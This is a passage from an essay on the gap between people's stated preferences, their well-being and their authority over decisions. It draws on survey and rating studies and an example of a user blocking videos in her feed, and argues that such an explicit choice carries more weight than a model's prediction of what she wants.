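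Stated preferences can also come from the kind of pressure that worries critics of endorsement. If Marta were asked about the dance-band videos in her feed, she might say she wanted fewer and then watch each one to the end. Her answer would match her higher-order desire, so in her case it would be a fairly good guide to what she endorses but a bad guide to what makes her happy. Someone less ashamed might give the same answer just because she was busy that week.

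How people answer also depends on how much thought they give the question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed people's instructions for an AI, collected in a survey of about 20 questions. Respondents took a median of 13 minutes, or roughly 40 seconds per question. When a language model sorted the same answers by the values they expressed, its agreement with the main human coder was 0.55, where 1 is perfect. A second person agreed with the main coder about as well, but neither was very reliable.

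None of these studies measures what is good for anyone. Milli and colleagues asked people how posts made them feel, which is relevant to their interests, but didn't establish which feed would make their lives go better. Asking observers doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Newman and colleagues' experiments, 161 adults read about people who felt good almost every day, rarely felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. Participants rated the happiness of those who lived morally good lives at 6.25 out of 7, and of those who lived morally bad lives at 5.21. An AI that learned about well-being from such ratings might underestimate how much a selfish person enjoyed her life.

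The experiments are even further from measuring authority. Students can report how much they blame JoJo, and a patient preference predictor can match people's answers about hypothetical treatments, but neither result shows whose wishes a helper ought to follow. Some participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. If Marta says in a survey that she wants fewer videos of dance bands, she gives the platform some evidence of her attitudes. If she blocks the videos in her settings, she has made a decision, and the platform should respect it even if its model predicts that she will miss them.
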